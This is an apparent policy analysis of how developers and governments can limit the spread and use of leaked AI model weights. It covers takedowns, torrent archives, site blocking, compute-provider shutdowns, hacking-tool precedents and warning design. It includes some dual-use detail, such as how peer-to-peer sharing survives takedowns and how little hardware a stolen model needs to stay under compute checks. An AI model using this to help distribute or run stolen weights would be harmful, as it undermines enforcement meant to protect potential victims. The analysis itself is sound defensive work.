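Critics of takedowns often cite the "Streisand effect". In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued over an aerial photograph of her house, one of thousands in an online archive of the California coast. People had downloaded the photograph six times before the lawsuit, including twice for her lawyers. In the following month more than 420,000 people visited the site.

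Her photograph was obscure until she sued, but the Claude Code leak was famous almost at once. A post on X that linked to the code had more than 29 million views by early the next day, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Claude's code* (2026). The Python rewrite appeared before GitHub could process the takedown requests, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. The notices therefore cannot have caused most of that attention, although the mistaken removals did lead to more news coverage.

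Takedowns clearly provoked people who already had the file. Jenkins describes developers rallying overnight because they expected Anthropic to act, and Civitai's users began archiving because the site had announced a ban. Presser wrote that when Meta shut off the LLaMA link, he at first shrugged it off and then realized that he "didn't have to accept defeat". After he set up the mirror, his post about the download got more than 140,000 views, and he assumed that thousands of people used the mirror.

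Some platforms add to the problem by publishing the notices they receive. Under its *DMCA takedown policy*, GitHub posts each sufficiently detailed notice in a public repository and sends the link to the affected user. Publishing the notices lets outsiders check for abuse, and it is how the public knows about Meta's 403 repositories. Delaying publication by a few weeks would preserve most of that benefit.

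The Streisand effect is also easy to overestimate, because people don't hear about the thousands of takedown notices that attract no attention. TorrentFreak (2024) reports that GitHub users copied some threatened repositories to keep the data safe, but a single takedown request removed most of the copies.

The risk of publicity thus depends on how well known the file already is. If millions of people have seen the link, a notice draws little extra attention. But if a model has gone unnoticed under a meaningless name, the developer should send private removal requests at the same time to every platform where it has found a copy, and say nothing in public until the platforms have acted. Mistral drew attention to Miqu even without requesting a removal, because Mensch's post confirmed that the file was genuine to everyone who had been guessing about it.

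## Can distribution and use be blocked where takedown fails?

A takedown request works only if a company stores the file and can delete it. Peer-to-peer sharing involves no such company, because the people who download a file also pass it on. Governments can still make the file harder to find, and they can target the computers that run the model.

### Sharing without a host

BitTorrent, which people used to spread LLaMA, splits a file into pieces. A 500-gigabyte model split into 16-megabyte pieces has about 30,000. A small description file, the torrent, contains hashes of the pieces, so a downloader can check each piece, whoever supplied it. A server called a tracker gives participants the addresses of others who have the file, but stores no pieces. Many torrents don't need a tracker, because participants can keep the list of addresses among themselves.

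A developer could look up participants' IP addresses and complain to their internet providers. But participants may live in dozens of countries, and new ones can join while a provider is handling the complaint. The file becomes unavailable only when the people online no longer have all the pieces between them. This happens to files that few people want, and large models are especially vulnerable because they take up so much disk space.

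An archive called LibreAGI tries to prevent this for open-weight models. *LibreAGI* (Park, 2026) describes the archive as a members-only tracker that gives members credits for keeping files available, at four times the usual rate when only one copy of a model remains. The Internet Archive first recorded the site on November 1, 2026, and the site does not name its operators.

On November 30, LibreAGI's public catalogue had 33 entries totalling about 936 gigabytes. Of these, 23 were abliterated models and 30 belonged to Alibaba's Qwen family. Hugging Face has far more abliterated models, with thousands now, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). LibreAGI's largest entry was 84.5 gigabytes, and its entire archive is smaller than a single trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter.

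LibreAGI also hadn't yet preserved any model removed from Hugging Face. Park found that all the source repositories in the catalogue were still there on December 1, but could not check whether members were sharing the files.

The archive's rules should keep out stolen weights, but they are not foolproof. Each file must match one in a public Hugging Face repository under one of three open licences, and a thief can put any licence on a repository. Although the operators review every upload, four compressed Qwen models appeared in the catalogue under a different licence from the one their source pages described.

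Closing LibreAGI would interrupt the sharing without deleting any copies. The catalogue contains enough information for someone else to set up a new tracker with the same file identifiers, and members who had kept their files could then find one another again. LibreAGI's privacy settings make it hard for non-members to download anything, so a successor with looser settings could make the files easier to get.

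Noema Atlas, a peer-to-peer network for models, is more open. Users can import a model that Hugging Face has removed, give it a title and a licence, and share it by private link or with everyone, according to AI-Radar's *Noema Atlas*. The software automatically shares weights that users download from public sources, so people can become distributors without really deciding to. Weights from private or restricted sources stay on the user's computer until the user agrees to share them.

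### Blocking one website or many

People usually find a torrent through a website that lists it, and a government can order internet providers to stop directing customers to that site. The files remain online, and users can get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country, or through a copy of the site at a new address.

The best evidence on whether such a weak barrier helps comes from film piracy. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) examines three rounds of court-ordered blocks in the United Kingdom. The first order covered six internet providers with 98% of the market, and the later rounds covered the same six.

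| Block | Sites | Piracy among affected users | Their use of paid legal streaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | The Pirate Bay alone | Moved to other pirate sites and VPNs | No increase |
| November 2013 | 19 | Fell | Rose, by a similar amount to 2014 |
| November 2014 | 53 | Fell | Rose by 7% to 12% |

Nearly everyone in the country faced the blocks at the same time, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. Instead, they compared people by how often they had visited the blocked sites before. The block should affect someone who used to visit 20 times a month more than someone who visited twice or never. If heavy users then increase their use of legal sites more than non-users do, the block is the likely cause, as long as the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. For an earlier report on the 2014 round, three of the researchers used monthly data on more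 than 50,000 people, according to Copyright Evidence's *Danaher, Smith and Telang (2016)*.

Danaher and colleagues think the number of blocked sites matters because switching takes effort. Someone who loses one pirate site probably knows another. After 53 sites are blocked, they may have to find an unfamiliar one, learn how it works and risk downloading malware, which makes a legal subscription more attractive. Another possible reason is that a large round of blocks makes enforcement look more serious.

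Removing files also seems to work better than shutting down a single site that links to them. Earlier studies that the researchers review found that film sales rose after the authorities shut down Megaupload, which stored more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated material. Shutting down Kino.to, a popular German site that only linked to films, had no such effect, and several new link sites soon replaced it. A state dealing with leaked weights should therefore start with the hosts and use website blocks for whatever remains online.

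The film industry had an interest in these results. Danaher, Smith and Telang disclosed in a 2015 draft of *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* that their research programme received unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, and said that nobody outside the team had editorial control. They also published the failure of the 2012 block, which is somewhat reassuring. A later study found that blocking reduced internet traffic, and so presumably piracy, but only marginally increased legal TV viewing, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds*.

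For leaked weights, the direction of these results is more useful than their size. The 7% to 12% figure measures extra legal viewing, not how many people gave up on piracy. Film fans also have a cheap substitute. A block could easily discourage somebody who only wants a free chatbot, because they can use one of thousands of open-weight models instead. But somebody who wants the leaked model because no published model can do the same things has a strong reason to keep looking.

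Court-ordered blocking can also be too slow. A British court ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay in April 2012, and they did so in May and June. Leaked weights could spread around the world in that time. A faster system would need an order that lets the authorities add new addresses without returning to court, as English judges have allowed for pirate broadcasts of live football since 2017.

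Fast blocking makes mistakes more likely. In 2025 Spanish internet providers blocked Cloudflare addresses during football matches to stop pirate streams, which also took down unrelated websites that shared those addresses. A milder option is a warning page that visitors have to click through. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, already reports dangerous websites to Cloudflare, which shows visitors a warning, according to the agency's *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2024–2025* (2025). A warning page in front of a list of leaked models would stop fewer people than a block, but it would do much less harm if the authorities picked the wrong site.

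### Search results, payments and servers

A search engine can remove a link even if the website is abroad. In one study that Danaher and colleagues describe, a company searched for pirated e-books, had websites remove them and had search engines stop listing them. Sales of the legal editions rose, though the study can't separate the effect of the search results from that of the removals. Search engines have little influence over links shared in chat groups, where the people keenest to get a leaked model would probably look first.

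Payment companies have more power over commercial sites than over archives run by volunteers. Their pressure led Civitai to ban models of real people, but LibreAGI pays its members in credits that cost nothing to issue, so a card company has little to cut off. Payment blocks would work better against someone who sells access to a leaked model, because customers need a convenient way to pay and many would not bother with cryptocurrency.

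Any website also needs a domain name and a server, and a state can act against those within its jurisdiction. The Australian Signals Directorate, for example, requested the removal of more than 168,000 malicious domains in the year to June 2025, according to its *ASD Annual Report 2024–25* (2025). That figure counts requests rather than completed removals, and most of the domains probably belonged to scams that nobody would defend. A site that lists mostly lawful open-weight models and one stolen model would be a harder case, and a request to remove only the stolen model's listing would be more proportionate than a request to take down the domain.

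### Shutting down a running model

Anyone with a copy of a large model still needs expensive processors to run it, and many people rent them. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) propose using compute providers as a second line of defence. Their paper mostly covers models that the developer still controls, and they concede that its main measures are largely unenforceable for open-weight models. But they argue in an appendix that a compute provider could identify who is running a stolen model and shut the model down.

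Investigators would start with an incident, such as a cyberattack or a public chatbot that seems to run on leaked weights, and trace it to a data centre. The provider would look up who had rented the processors, find out whether the model was stolen or derived from a stolen one, and if so, shut it down. O'Brien and colleagues compare this to closing an anonymous website that sells illegal drugs by going to the company that owns the server.

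They suggest several preparations:

- Providers could report how much computing power each customer uses. They already have this information because they bill by the hour.
- They could check the identity of customers who rent a lot, for example new customers who take more than 1,000 chips for three months.
- Police and providers could set up a direct line for urgent cases.
- Customers could have to register a model before running it on a large scale, though O'Brien and colleagues expect this to be difficult to verify and enforce.

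The proposal relies on the fact that most large AI services run in a few companies' data centres. Big models need more memory than one processor has, and large data centres usually offer the cheapest computing.

Identifying the model is the hardest step. A cloud provider can see how many processors a customer is using, but a stolen model and a lawful open-weight model of the same size produce similar loads. If the provider could read the weights or query the model, it could compare the model's fingerprint with that of the stolen one. But customers such as hospitals and banks have good reasons to keep their data private and would not want their provider searching their files for stolen models.

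The US Commerce Department published a draft rule in January 2024 that would support parts of this proposal. It would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, and to report when one of them trains a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks would help investigators trace the user of a stolen model, but the reporting duty would not, because running a finished model involves no training.

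In the EU, the Digital Services Act treats cloud computing as a form of hosting, so a notice about illegal content could in principle go to a compute provider. It is less clear whether a model in a rented processor's memory counts as stored content. Cloud companies' standard terms generally forbid illegal use, so a provider that receives good evidence can suspend an account without waiting for a court. However, this right does not oblige the provider to search for leaked weights.

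### How much hardware does a leaked model need?

A model with one trillion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each, takes up

10^12 × 4 / 8 = 5 × 10^11 bytes, or 500 gigabytes.

A common type of AI server has eight processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes in total. The compressed model fits on one such server, with 140 gigabytes left for the text it is processing. At 8 bits per parameter, the model would need at least 13 of these processors, and therefore two servers.

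O'Brien and colleagues give 1,000 processors as an example threshold for checking a new customer, and the server's eight are less than 1% of that. At an assumed $3 per processor per hour, the server would cost $24 an hour to rent. The thief could also buy one second-hand and keep it in an office, which would involve no compute provider.

One server can do a lot of work. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so this model needs about 2 × 10^12 operations per token. An H100, a widely used AI processor, can do about 10^15 operations per second. If eight of them achieve a quarter of that speed, they produce

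8 × 10^15 × 0.25 / (2 × 10^12) = 1,000 tokens per second.

That is enough for 50 conversations, or 50 AI agents working in parallel, at 20 tokens per second each.

A public service needs far more hardware. If a million people each use 10,000 tokens a day, the service must produce about 116,000 tokens per second. That takes 116 servers, or nearly 930 processors, even if demand is spread evenly across the day. In practice, demand would be higher at some hours, which would push the number of processors needed above 1,000.

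This estimate assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token. Many of the largest models use only a small fraction of them, so a service could be several times smaller and stay under the threshold. But anyone serving a million people also has to advertise and probably collect payments, so investigators would have other ways to find them.

Compute controls are therefore much better at stopping a popular service than a small group. A ransomware gang could do serious damage with 50 agents, and someone seeking help with a biological weapon might need only one conversation. A threshold low enough to catch a single server would cover huge numbers of ordinary customers, including universities and small companies, and the checks still wouldn't reveal which customer was running stolen weights.

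### What happened to unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that security teams use to simulate attacks on their own networks. Criminals obtained older versions, removed the copy protection and used them in real attacks. Fortra, which owns Cobalt Strike, could not get those copies back, so it targeted the servers running them.

Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) announced the campaign with Fortra and an association that shares security information among healthcare organisations in April 2023. A week earlier, a federal court in New York had allowed the partners to seize domain names and take down servers that hosted the cracked software, according to Vumetric's *Microsoft and Fortra crack down on malicious Cobalt Strike servers* (2023). The companies' case relied partly on copyright, which protects ordinary software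 much more clearly than it protects model weights.

According to Fortra's *Update Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike*, the number of unauthorised copies Fortra observed fell by 80% in two years, and the partners seized more than 200 domains. The average time from detection to takedown fell to less than one week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

Police forces joined in 2024 with Operation Morpheus, led by Britain's National Crime Agency. Investigators reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and the providers took down 593 of them (86%). This is probably the best available estimate of how often providers cooperate when police from several countries ask them to act against clearly criminal servers. The other 97 addresses may have belonged to companies that refused, or the criminals may have moved before the request arrived.

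Fortra published most of these figures and has an interest in showing that its product is safe. The 80% also covers only copies Fortra could see. Some criminals switched to similar tools, so attacks may have fallen by less than the number of copies did. Taking down a server does not delete the file from the criminal's laptop, so Fortra keeps scanning for copies and sending new notices.

Cobalt Strike is easier to find than a leaked model would be. Its servers have to communicate with the infected computers they control, and researchers can scan the internet for the pattern of that communication. Someone who runs a leaked model in private doesn't have to accept any outside connections. A campaign like the one against Cobalt Strike could work against public services based on leaked weights, but it would have to continue for years, and somebody would need to pay for permanent monitoring, as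 Fortra does for Cobalt Strike, its own product. A developer might lose interest in paying once it had released a better model.

### Deleting stolen data from ZServers

Criminals pay some hosting companies, known as "bulletproof" hosts, to ignore complaints and takedown requests. ZServers, a Russian company with servers in Amsterdam, was one of them.

In 2022 hackers stole the personal data of nearly 10 million customers of Medibank, an Australian health insurer. ITPro's *The Zservers takedown is another big win for law enforcement* (2025) puts the stolen data at 502 gigabytes, almost exactly the size of the compressed model in the calculation above. The Australian Signals Directorate traced the data to ZServers. According to Risky Business' *ASD torched Zservers data while admins were drunk*, the notes to a security podcast, the agency then wiped it from ZServers' machines.

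Abigail Bradshaw, head of the Australian Signals Directorate, said the agency had deleted about 250 terabytes of stolen data in a year, ITPro reported. That total covers several bulletproof hosts, so ZServers held only part of it. The agency confirms that an offensive operation disrupted the servers holding the stolen data, but its annual threat report gives no figure for deletions. Nobody outside the government appears to have checked the amount.

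In February 2025 Australia, Britain and the United States sanctioned ZServers. Under the Australian sanctions, anyone who provides assets to the company or five of its employees, or deals with their assets, can go to prison for up to ten years. A few days later Dutch police raided a site in Amsterdam and seized 127 servers. The police could take the machines only because they were in the Netherlands, while the agency's hackers could act wherever they had access.

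The operation shows that a government can delete a file of this size from a host that ignores takedown requests. The agency had tracked the group for about two and a half years, and Bradshaw called the operation "one of our most complex and longest", according to Powell's *ASD leads global strike on cyber crooks*. By then, the hackers had had more than enough time to make other copies. The deletion was still worthwhile for Medibank's customers because it removed one place where criminals could get their data. Deleting a copy of leaked model weights would have the same limited benefit.

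Few governments could do this alone, and making it routine would be unwise. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Offensive cyber* describes such operations as targeted intrusions into foreign networks that need explicit government authorisation. A mistake could destroy an innocent customer's data on the same server. Investigators would also want to copy the evidence first.

### When another state has the weights

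Both campaigns targeted criminals and the companies that served them. A foreign intelligence service that had stolen a model would be a much harder target, because it could run the model on its own processors without needing websites, payments or rented servers. No published case shows a government deleting stolen model weights from another government's computers, so what follows is inference.

An attacker would have to find and delete every copy, including those on offline drives. If one backup survived, the other state could restore the model within minutes. The operation would also reveal how the attacker got into the network, and the attacker would probably lose that access. Even if the operation succeeded, the attacker could not confirm it, because no one can detect an offline copy from outside. The other state might also retaliate, and international law may not permit the operation.

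The best opportunity to block distribution probably comes during the theft. Hackers often send stolen data through rented servers in other countries before moving it home. If the developer notices quickly and one of those countries is willing to help, police there could seize the server while it still holds the only complete stolen copy. The transfer may take only a few hours, so the police would need to receive the request and act on it the same day.

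Later on, an operation could still delay the use of a stolen model. Disrupting a data centre for two weeks would be worthwhile if defenders needed that time to fix software flaws that the model could exploit. It could also slow a state that wanted to use the model to train a stronger one, since training requires large clusters that are hard to hide or replace. It would do little against a few servers in a government building.

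Intelligence gathering may be more valuable than sabotage. According to Powell, the operation against the Russian network began by collecting information from it and disrupted it afterwards. A state of origin that learned which government had its model, and how that government was using it, would know which potential victims to warn first.

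## Who should be warned after a leak, and do warnings work?

A warning after a leak can have two audiences. Deterrent warnings tell people who might download or misuse the weights that using the model may be illegal and that investigators may trace them. Defensive warnings are for those who would be harmed by misuse, such as hospitals, water companies and software companies, and explain what to repair. The two audiences need separate messages because a deterrent warning doesn't help a water company protect its systems, and a list of unrepaired flaws could help an attacker.

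### Adverts, letters and pop-up messages

Nobody appears to have tested deterrent warnings on people looking for leaked models, so the evidence comes from other online offences. The closest match is probably a campaign by Britain's National Crime Agency against "booters", websites that typically charge $10 to $20 a month to flood a victim's internet connection with traffic. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the agency ran Google adverts aimed at young people in the UK who searched for booters, telling them that such attacks are illegal. In January 2018 the adverts appeared about 12,700 times and got 517 clicks.

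*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured the adverts' effect using decoy servers that record attacks around the world. It indexed the number of attacks on British and American addresses to 100 in June 2016. In 2017 both indices were rising, with slopes of 3.2 for the UK and 5.3 for the United States. While the adverts ran, the American slope increased to 6.8 and the British slope fell to -0.1. Attacks on the UK stayed flat until August, about two months after the adverts stopped, and then grew again.

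That is a large effect for a cheap campaign, but it was measured in only one country and one period. A British court sentenced a teenager in a well-known booter case at about the time the adverts began, and attacks on the UK fell by 20% for the next three weeks. The researchers also grouped attacks by the country where the victim was, so they had to assume that most customers attack people in their own country.

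A later evaluation of seven campaigns in six European countries was less encouraging. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) compared those countries with six similar ones without adverts and found, across about two million attacks, mixed effects and no clear short-term reduction. One reason may be that many attackers never saw the adverts. In one booter's records, only 48% of the attacks on Dutch targets came from within the Netherlands. In Norway, Google ended the campaign early for an alleged breach of its advertising rules, so police who want to use adverts after a leak should settle the details with search companies beforehand.

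Under France's 2009 Hadopi law, a public authority sent warning letters to individual internet subscribers when it detected illegal file-sharing on their connections. Someone who got three letters in a year risked a fine of up to €1,500 and a month without internet access. In the first 15 months, the authority sent 736,000 people a first letter, 62,000 a second and 165 a third, according to The Register's *Is France's 'three strikes' anti-piracy banhammer working?* (2012). So only about 8% of those who got a first letter had received a second. Some of the rest probably stopped sharing files, but others may have switched to a VPN or streaming sites, or not yet been caught again.

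Danaher, Smith and colleagues looked at legal sales instead in *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*. They compared France with other European countries and concluded that awareness of the law had raised French iTunes sales by 22% to 25%. Techdirt's *iPhone Data Debunks Recording Industry's Report* (2012) objected that the iPhone's popularity could explain the rise, since new iPhone owners have a reason to use iTunes. But sales rose more in genres with a lot of piracy, which the iPhone would not explain so easily. The rise also began before the authority had sent any letters, so news of the law may have mattered more than the letters.

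Warnings can also appear when someone searches. From March 2022 to August 2023, people in the UK who searched for child abuse images on the pornography site Pornhub saw a warning and a chatbot that offered help with stopping. The site displayed the warning 2.8 million times, and such searches fell, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *reThink Chatbot evaluation*. The evaluators' slides, *reThink Chatbot*, add that most sessions contained only one such search and that most users appeared to stop after the warning, though the effect weakened over time. Users asked for more information only 1,656 times, about once per 1,700 displays. Nobody knows how many users continued searching on other sites.

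Experiments with warning banners also had mixed results, according to Moneva and Leukfeldt's review. Some banners halved visits to a website advertising barely legal pornography. Banners on computers that hackers had broken into did not reduce the number of break-ins, although the intruders seemed to leave sooner.

These results suggest that warnings can deter people who are curious but not yet committed, if they see the message before they act. In the University of Cambridge's *Prevention better than cure at keeping young users from getting involved*, the booter researchers cautioned that the adverts might not work on people who were already involved. A ransomware gang would ignore an advert about leaked weights. Casual downloaders are still worth deterring, because each could pass the file on and an advert costs very little. The best places for a warning are the search results for the model's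 name and the page from which a platform has removed the file.

### What a deterrent warning can honestly threaten

The French letters could name a specific offence and penalty. A warning about weights has a weaker legal basis and would have to rely mainly on trade secret law. In the United States, someone who acquires a trade secret can be liable if they know, or have reason to know, that it is stolen. A warning gives people that knowledge, so it can change their legal position as well as their behaviour, at least while the weights still count as secret.

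The message should therefore tell people that the file is stolen, that downloading or using it may be illegal, and that crimes committed with it are still crimes even if downloading it is legal. It should also mention malware, because a fake copy of a famous model would make good bait, like the suspicious packages that followed the Claude Code leak. The malware warning appeals to downloaders' self-interest and holds even if the legal threat is weak.

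### Finding out who downloaded the file

In May 2021 criminals broke into the computers of Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), and stole patient data. That month the High Court ordered anyone who had the data, and had notice of the order, to hand it over. It also ordered the unknown defendants to identify themselves. The criminals were unlikely to comply, but a company or researcher with a copy had a strong reason to, because ignoring a court order can lead to a fine or prison.

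About 27 of the stolen files then appeared on VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that checks files for malware. Users had downloaded the material 23 times before it came down on May 25, according to the Irish Examiner's *HSE seeks order to help find who uploaded or downloaded files*. VirusTotal's owner, Chronicle, wanted to help but said that data protection law prevented it from naming users without a court order.

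The HSE therefore applied for a court order the following month, and Chronicle did not oppose it. The court required the company to hand over subscribers' details, including email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, according to the Irish Examiner's *IT firms ordered to hand over details of those who downloaded information*. The HSE's barrister accepted that courts should make such orders sparingly, according to The Irish Times' *Orders granted requiring Google owned firms to provide detail of identities*, but argued that the breach of confidentiality was clear.

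A developer could use the same approach for leaked weights, but the HSE's case was an easy one. The theft was beyond doubt, the company cooperated and the files had been downloaded only 23 times. Even so, the HSE was still asking for names in June, and by then anyone with a copy could already have passed it on. Many VirusTotal users are security researchers, so a first letter should ask what they did with the file and request its deletion before accusing them of anything.

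Privacy law generally allows identifying people but restricts who can get their names. In the EU, IP addresses usually count as personal data, and a court order gives the platform a legal basis for sharing them. In April 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that France's anti-piracy authority could match IP addresses with subscribers' identities even for copyright infringements, as long as there were safeguards, such as keeping the different types of data strictly separate. American law generally requires the government to get a subpoena or something similar before a platform gives it account records, except in emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury.

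The platform could write to the downloaders itself, which would be quicker and need no disclosure. Hugging Face, for example, could email every user who downloaded a leaked model while logged in, explain that the file was stolen and ask them to delete it. This would probably be lawful in the EU, because the platform would be using its own records for a closely related purpose. But it would miss many people, since users can download most public models without an account, and the platform may have only an IP address for those who do.

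Investigators can also collect the IP addresses of people who share the file over BitTorrent. An IP address identifies an internet connection rather than the person using it, and a VPN hides that connection. Investigators can therefore honestly warn people that they may be traced, but usually can't honestly claim to know who they are.

Police could also use decoys. The National Crime Agency set up fake booter websites, which several thousand people visited. Investigators collected the details of those who registered for the supposed attack service, and the agency or the police then contacted those in the UK. Fake copies of a leaked model could work in a similar way, and would make people less willing to trust the real ones. But a convincing decoy could also advertise the leak to people who would never have looked for it. Countries also differ in how much of this they allow police to do.

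### Alerts about stolen radioactive sources

With radioactive material, one public alert can warn both the public and whoever has the material. In December 2013, thieves in Mexico stole a truck carrying a cobalt-60 source from a hospital to a waste storage site. They probably wanted the truck, not the source. The authorities alerted the public and the IAEA, which warned that the source would be extremely dangerous to anyone who removed it from its shielding. Searchers found the source two days after the theft, already outside its shielding.

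Giving no warning can be much worse. In Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987, scavengers took a caesium-137 source from an abandoned clinic and broke it open. The authorities took 16 days to learn what it was, and four people died.

These alerts are useful because the danger is physical and the advice is simple: don't touch the object, keep away and call this number. The thief has as much reason to follow it as anyone else. Leaked weights do not injure the person who holds them, and the public cannot protect itself by keeping away from a file. The cases below are a better guide because they involve stolen tools for attacking computers.

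### When attackers stole FireEye's and the NSA's tools

In December 2020 the American security company FireEye announced that hackers had stolen the tools it used to test its customers' defences. It did not know whether the thieves would use the tools or publish them. It released more than 300 countermeasures with the announcement, mostly rules that security software could use to detect the tools. It also listed 16 known software flaws that customers should fix first. None of the tools relied on a flaw unknown to the software's maker, so the list gave attackers little new information.

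No major attack with the stolen tools became public afterwards. The countermeasures may have helped, but the US government later blamed Russian foreign intelligence for the wider campaign, and such an agency has its own tools and little reason to publish FireEye's. Publishing a list of repairs also didn't ensure that organizations made them. Soon after the announcement, the security company Qualys counted more than seven million unrepaired instances of the listed flaws on its customers' machines.

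The theft of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA) ended much worse. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the tools in August 2016. One of the stolen tools, EternalBlue, used a flaw in Windows to take over computers remotely. The *Washington Post* reported in May 2017 that the NSA had warned Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft. Microsoft released a patch on March 14, 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on April 14.

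Defenders therefore had 31 days to install the repair before the tool became public, and 59 days before the WannaCry ransomware used it on May 12. WannaCry still infected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of 236 hospital trusts, even though the health service's IT agency had sent alerts in March and April telling trusts to install the repair.

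The NSA's private warning to Microsoft was clearly worthwhile, because without it there would have been no patch when the tool came out. But it came late, after the NSA had reportedly used the flaw for more than five years, and seven months passed between the first Shadow Brokers release and Microsoft's patch. Microsoft also didn't tell its customers that a thief had a working attack. Knowing this might have persuaded more of them to install the patch quickly.

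### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

A recent case that did not involve a leak shows how hard it is to warn defenders without informing attackers. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

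On December 2 the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the affected systems. Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, quotes a cryptographer who was surprised to see such a warning from the NSA and called it quite rare.

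The same day, the NSA published guidance for the operators of the government's most sensitive networks. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agency told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, move to newer standards that can resist quantum computers, and use larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. The guidance did not say that anyone had broken the listed methods.

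Outsiders used the list to guess what was wrong. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from it that the secret discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves (Soghoian 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). Others relied on hints from people who might have had inside knowledge. Soghoian worries that the resulting panic will lead to rushed upgrades, which cost more than planned ones and can take important systems offline.

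*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was, and that cryptocurrencies plunged. Part of the confusion arose because Anthropic had published a separate, theoretical attack on newer encryption standards two days before the government's warning, and many people mixed the two up.

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement to reduce alarm. They confirmed the discoveries, explained that the newer US standards did not share the weaknesses, and announced that they would finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

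Withholding the methods makes sense when many systems are still exposed. Anthropic had been more open in July about weaknesses it found that did not affect any system in use, describing the attacks in detail in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). But the December case also suggests that vagueness protects systems only briefly. A skilled reader can work out roughly where the flaw is from a repair list, and people rely more on rumours when there are fewer official facts.

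Secrecy would achieve even less with leaked weights. In December the companies still controlled the methods and the models that found them. Someone with a stolen copy of such a model could ask it to look for the same weaknesses, and if they had read a public statement that the model had found some, they would know the effort was worthwhile.

### What a warning about weights should contain

No government has published a template for these warnings, so the recommendations here are inferred from the cases above. A defensive warning needs to cover what the model can do, who its likely targets are, what to fix and how to recognize an attack. Trusted defenders, such as software makers and national cybersecurity teams, should get more detail than the public.

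| Content | For trusted defenders | For the public |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Test results, including which attacks the model completed without help | A plain description, such as "can break into poorly maintained office networks" |
| Likely targets | Named products and organizations | Sectors, such as hospitals or water companies |
| Repairs | Flaws that have no repair yet, and temporary protections | Available repairs, in order of urgency |
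| Signs of use | Detection rules and samples of the model's attack code | Signs that ordinary staff could notice, and whom to call |
| Leave out | Prompts that get past the model's safeguards, unless the recipient needs them for testing | Those prompts, unrepaired flaws and the places where people can find the file |

A warning that covers only the first two rows is of limited use. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The companies named hospitals and water treatment plants among the targets. That may help a hospital's IT manager get a bigger budget, but it doesn't identify which machine needs fixing immediately.

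Signs of use are the hardest part of a warning to write. FireEye could write detection rules because its tools were fixed programs, whereas a model can write new attack code each time. The developer could still run its own copy against a test network and record any patterns, such as the order in which the model tries things or the comments it leaves in its code. These would be less reliable than FireEye's rules, and an attacker could change them by retraining the model.

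The developer has an advantage in getting software flaws repaired, because it still has the model and usually has far more computing power than the thief. It can use the model to search important software for flaws and report them to the makers before an attacker finds them. If the developer uses 1,000 servers for this and the thief has one, the developer can do in a day what would take the thief almost three years. The gap would be much smaller if the thief were a foreign government with its own data centres. A repair also protects only those who install it, as WannaCry showed.

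If a leaked model could help someone make a biological weapon, there may be no fix to install. Whoever issues the warning would then ask companies that sell synthetic DNA or laboratory equipment to check orders more carefully, and would alert health authorities that watch for unusual outbreaks. A warning that published the exact weapon or the missing step that the model supplies would help attackers.

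### When publicity helps the wrong people

A public warning deters some people who already know about the leak, but it also tells others that there is something to look for, much as a takedown can. Suppose K people know where to find the weights and the warning deters a share d of them. It also reaches N people who had not heard of the leak, and a share a of them go and download the file. The change in the number of downloads is

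a × N − d × K.

Whether a public warning prevents more downloads than it causes depends mostly on how well known the leak already is. If 200 people know about an obscure upload and the warning deters 30% of them from downloading it, it prevents 60 downloads. If a million others read the warning and one in 1,000 finds and downloads the weights, it causes 1,000 new downloads. If a million people already know about the leak and another million hear of it through the warning, the same rates give 300,000 downloads prevented and still only 1,000 caused. These rates are invented, and the evidence on deterrent warnings is too mixed to estimate real ones.

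Deterrent adverts therefore make sense after a public posting that has attracted attention. While a thief holds the weights privately, there is almost nobody to deter, and an announcement could attract buyers or alert the thief if investigators are still following them.

The developer should warn software makers as soon as it has good evidence of a theft, even if the weights haven't appeared online. The NSA's experience suggests that it is dangerous to hope a thief will keep a stolen tool private. The developer can wait to tell the wider public until the main repairs are ready, unless the weights become public or attacks begin first. In either case, attackers already have what they need, and silence mostly hurts the defenders who haven't been warned.

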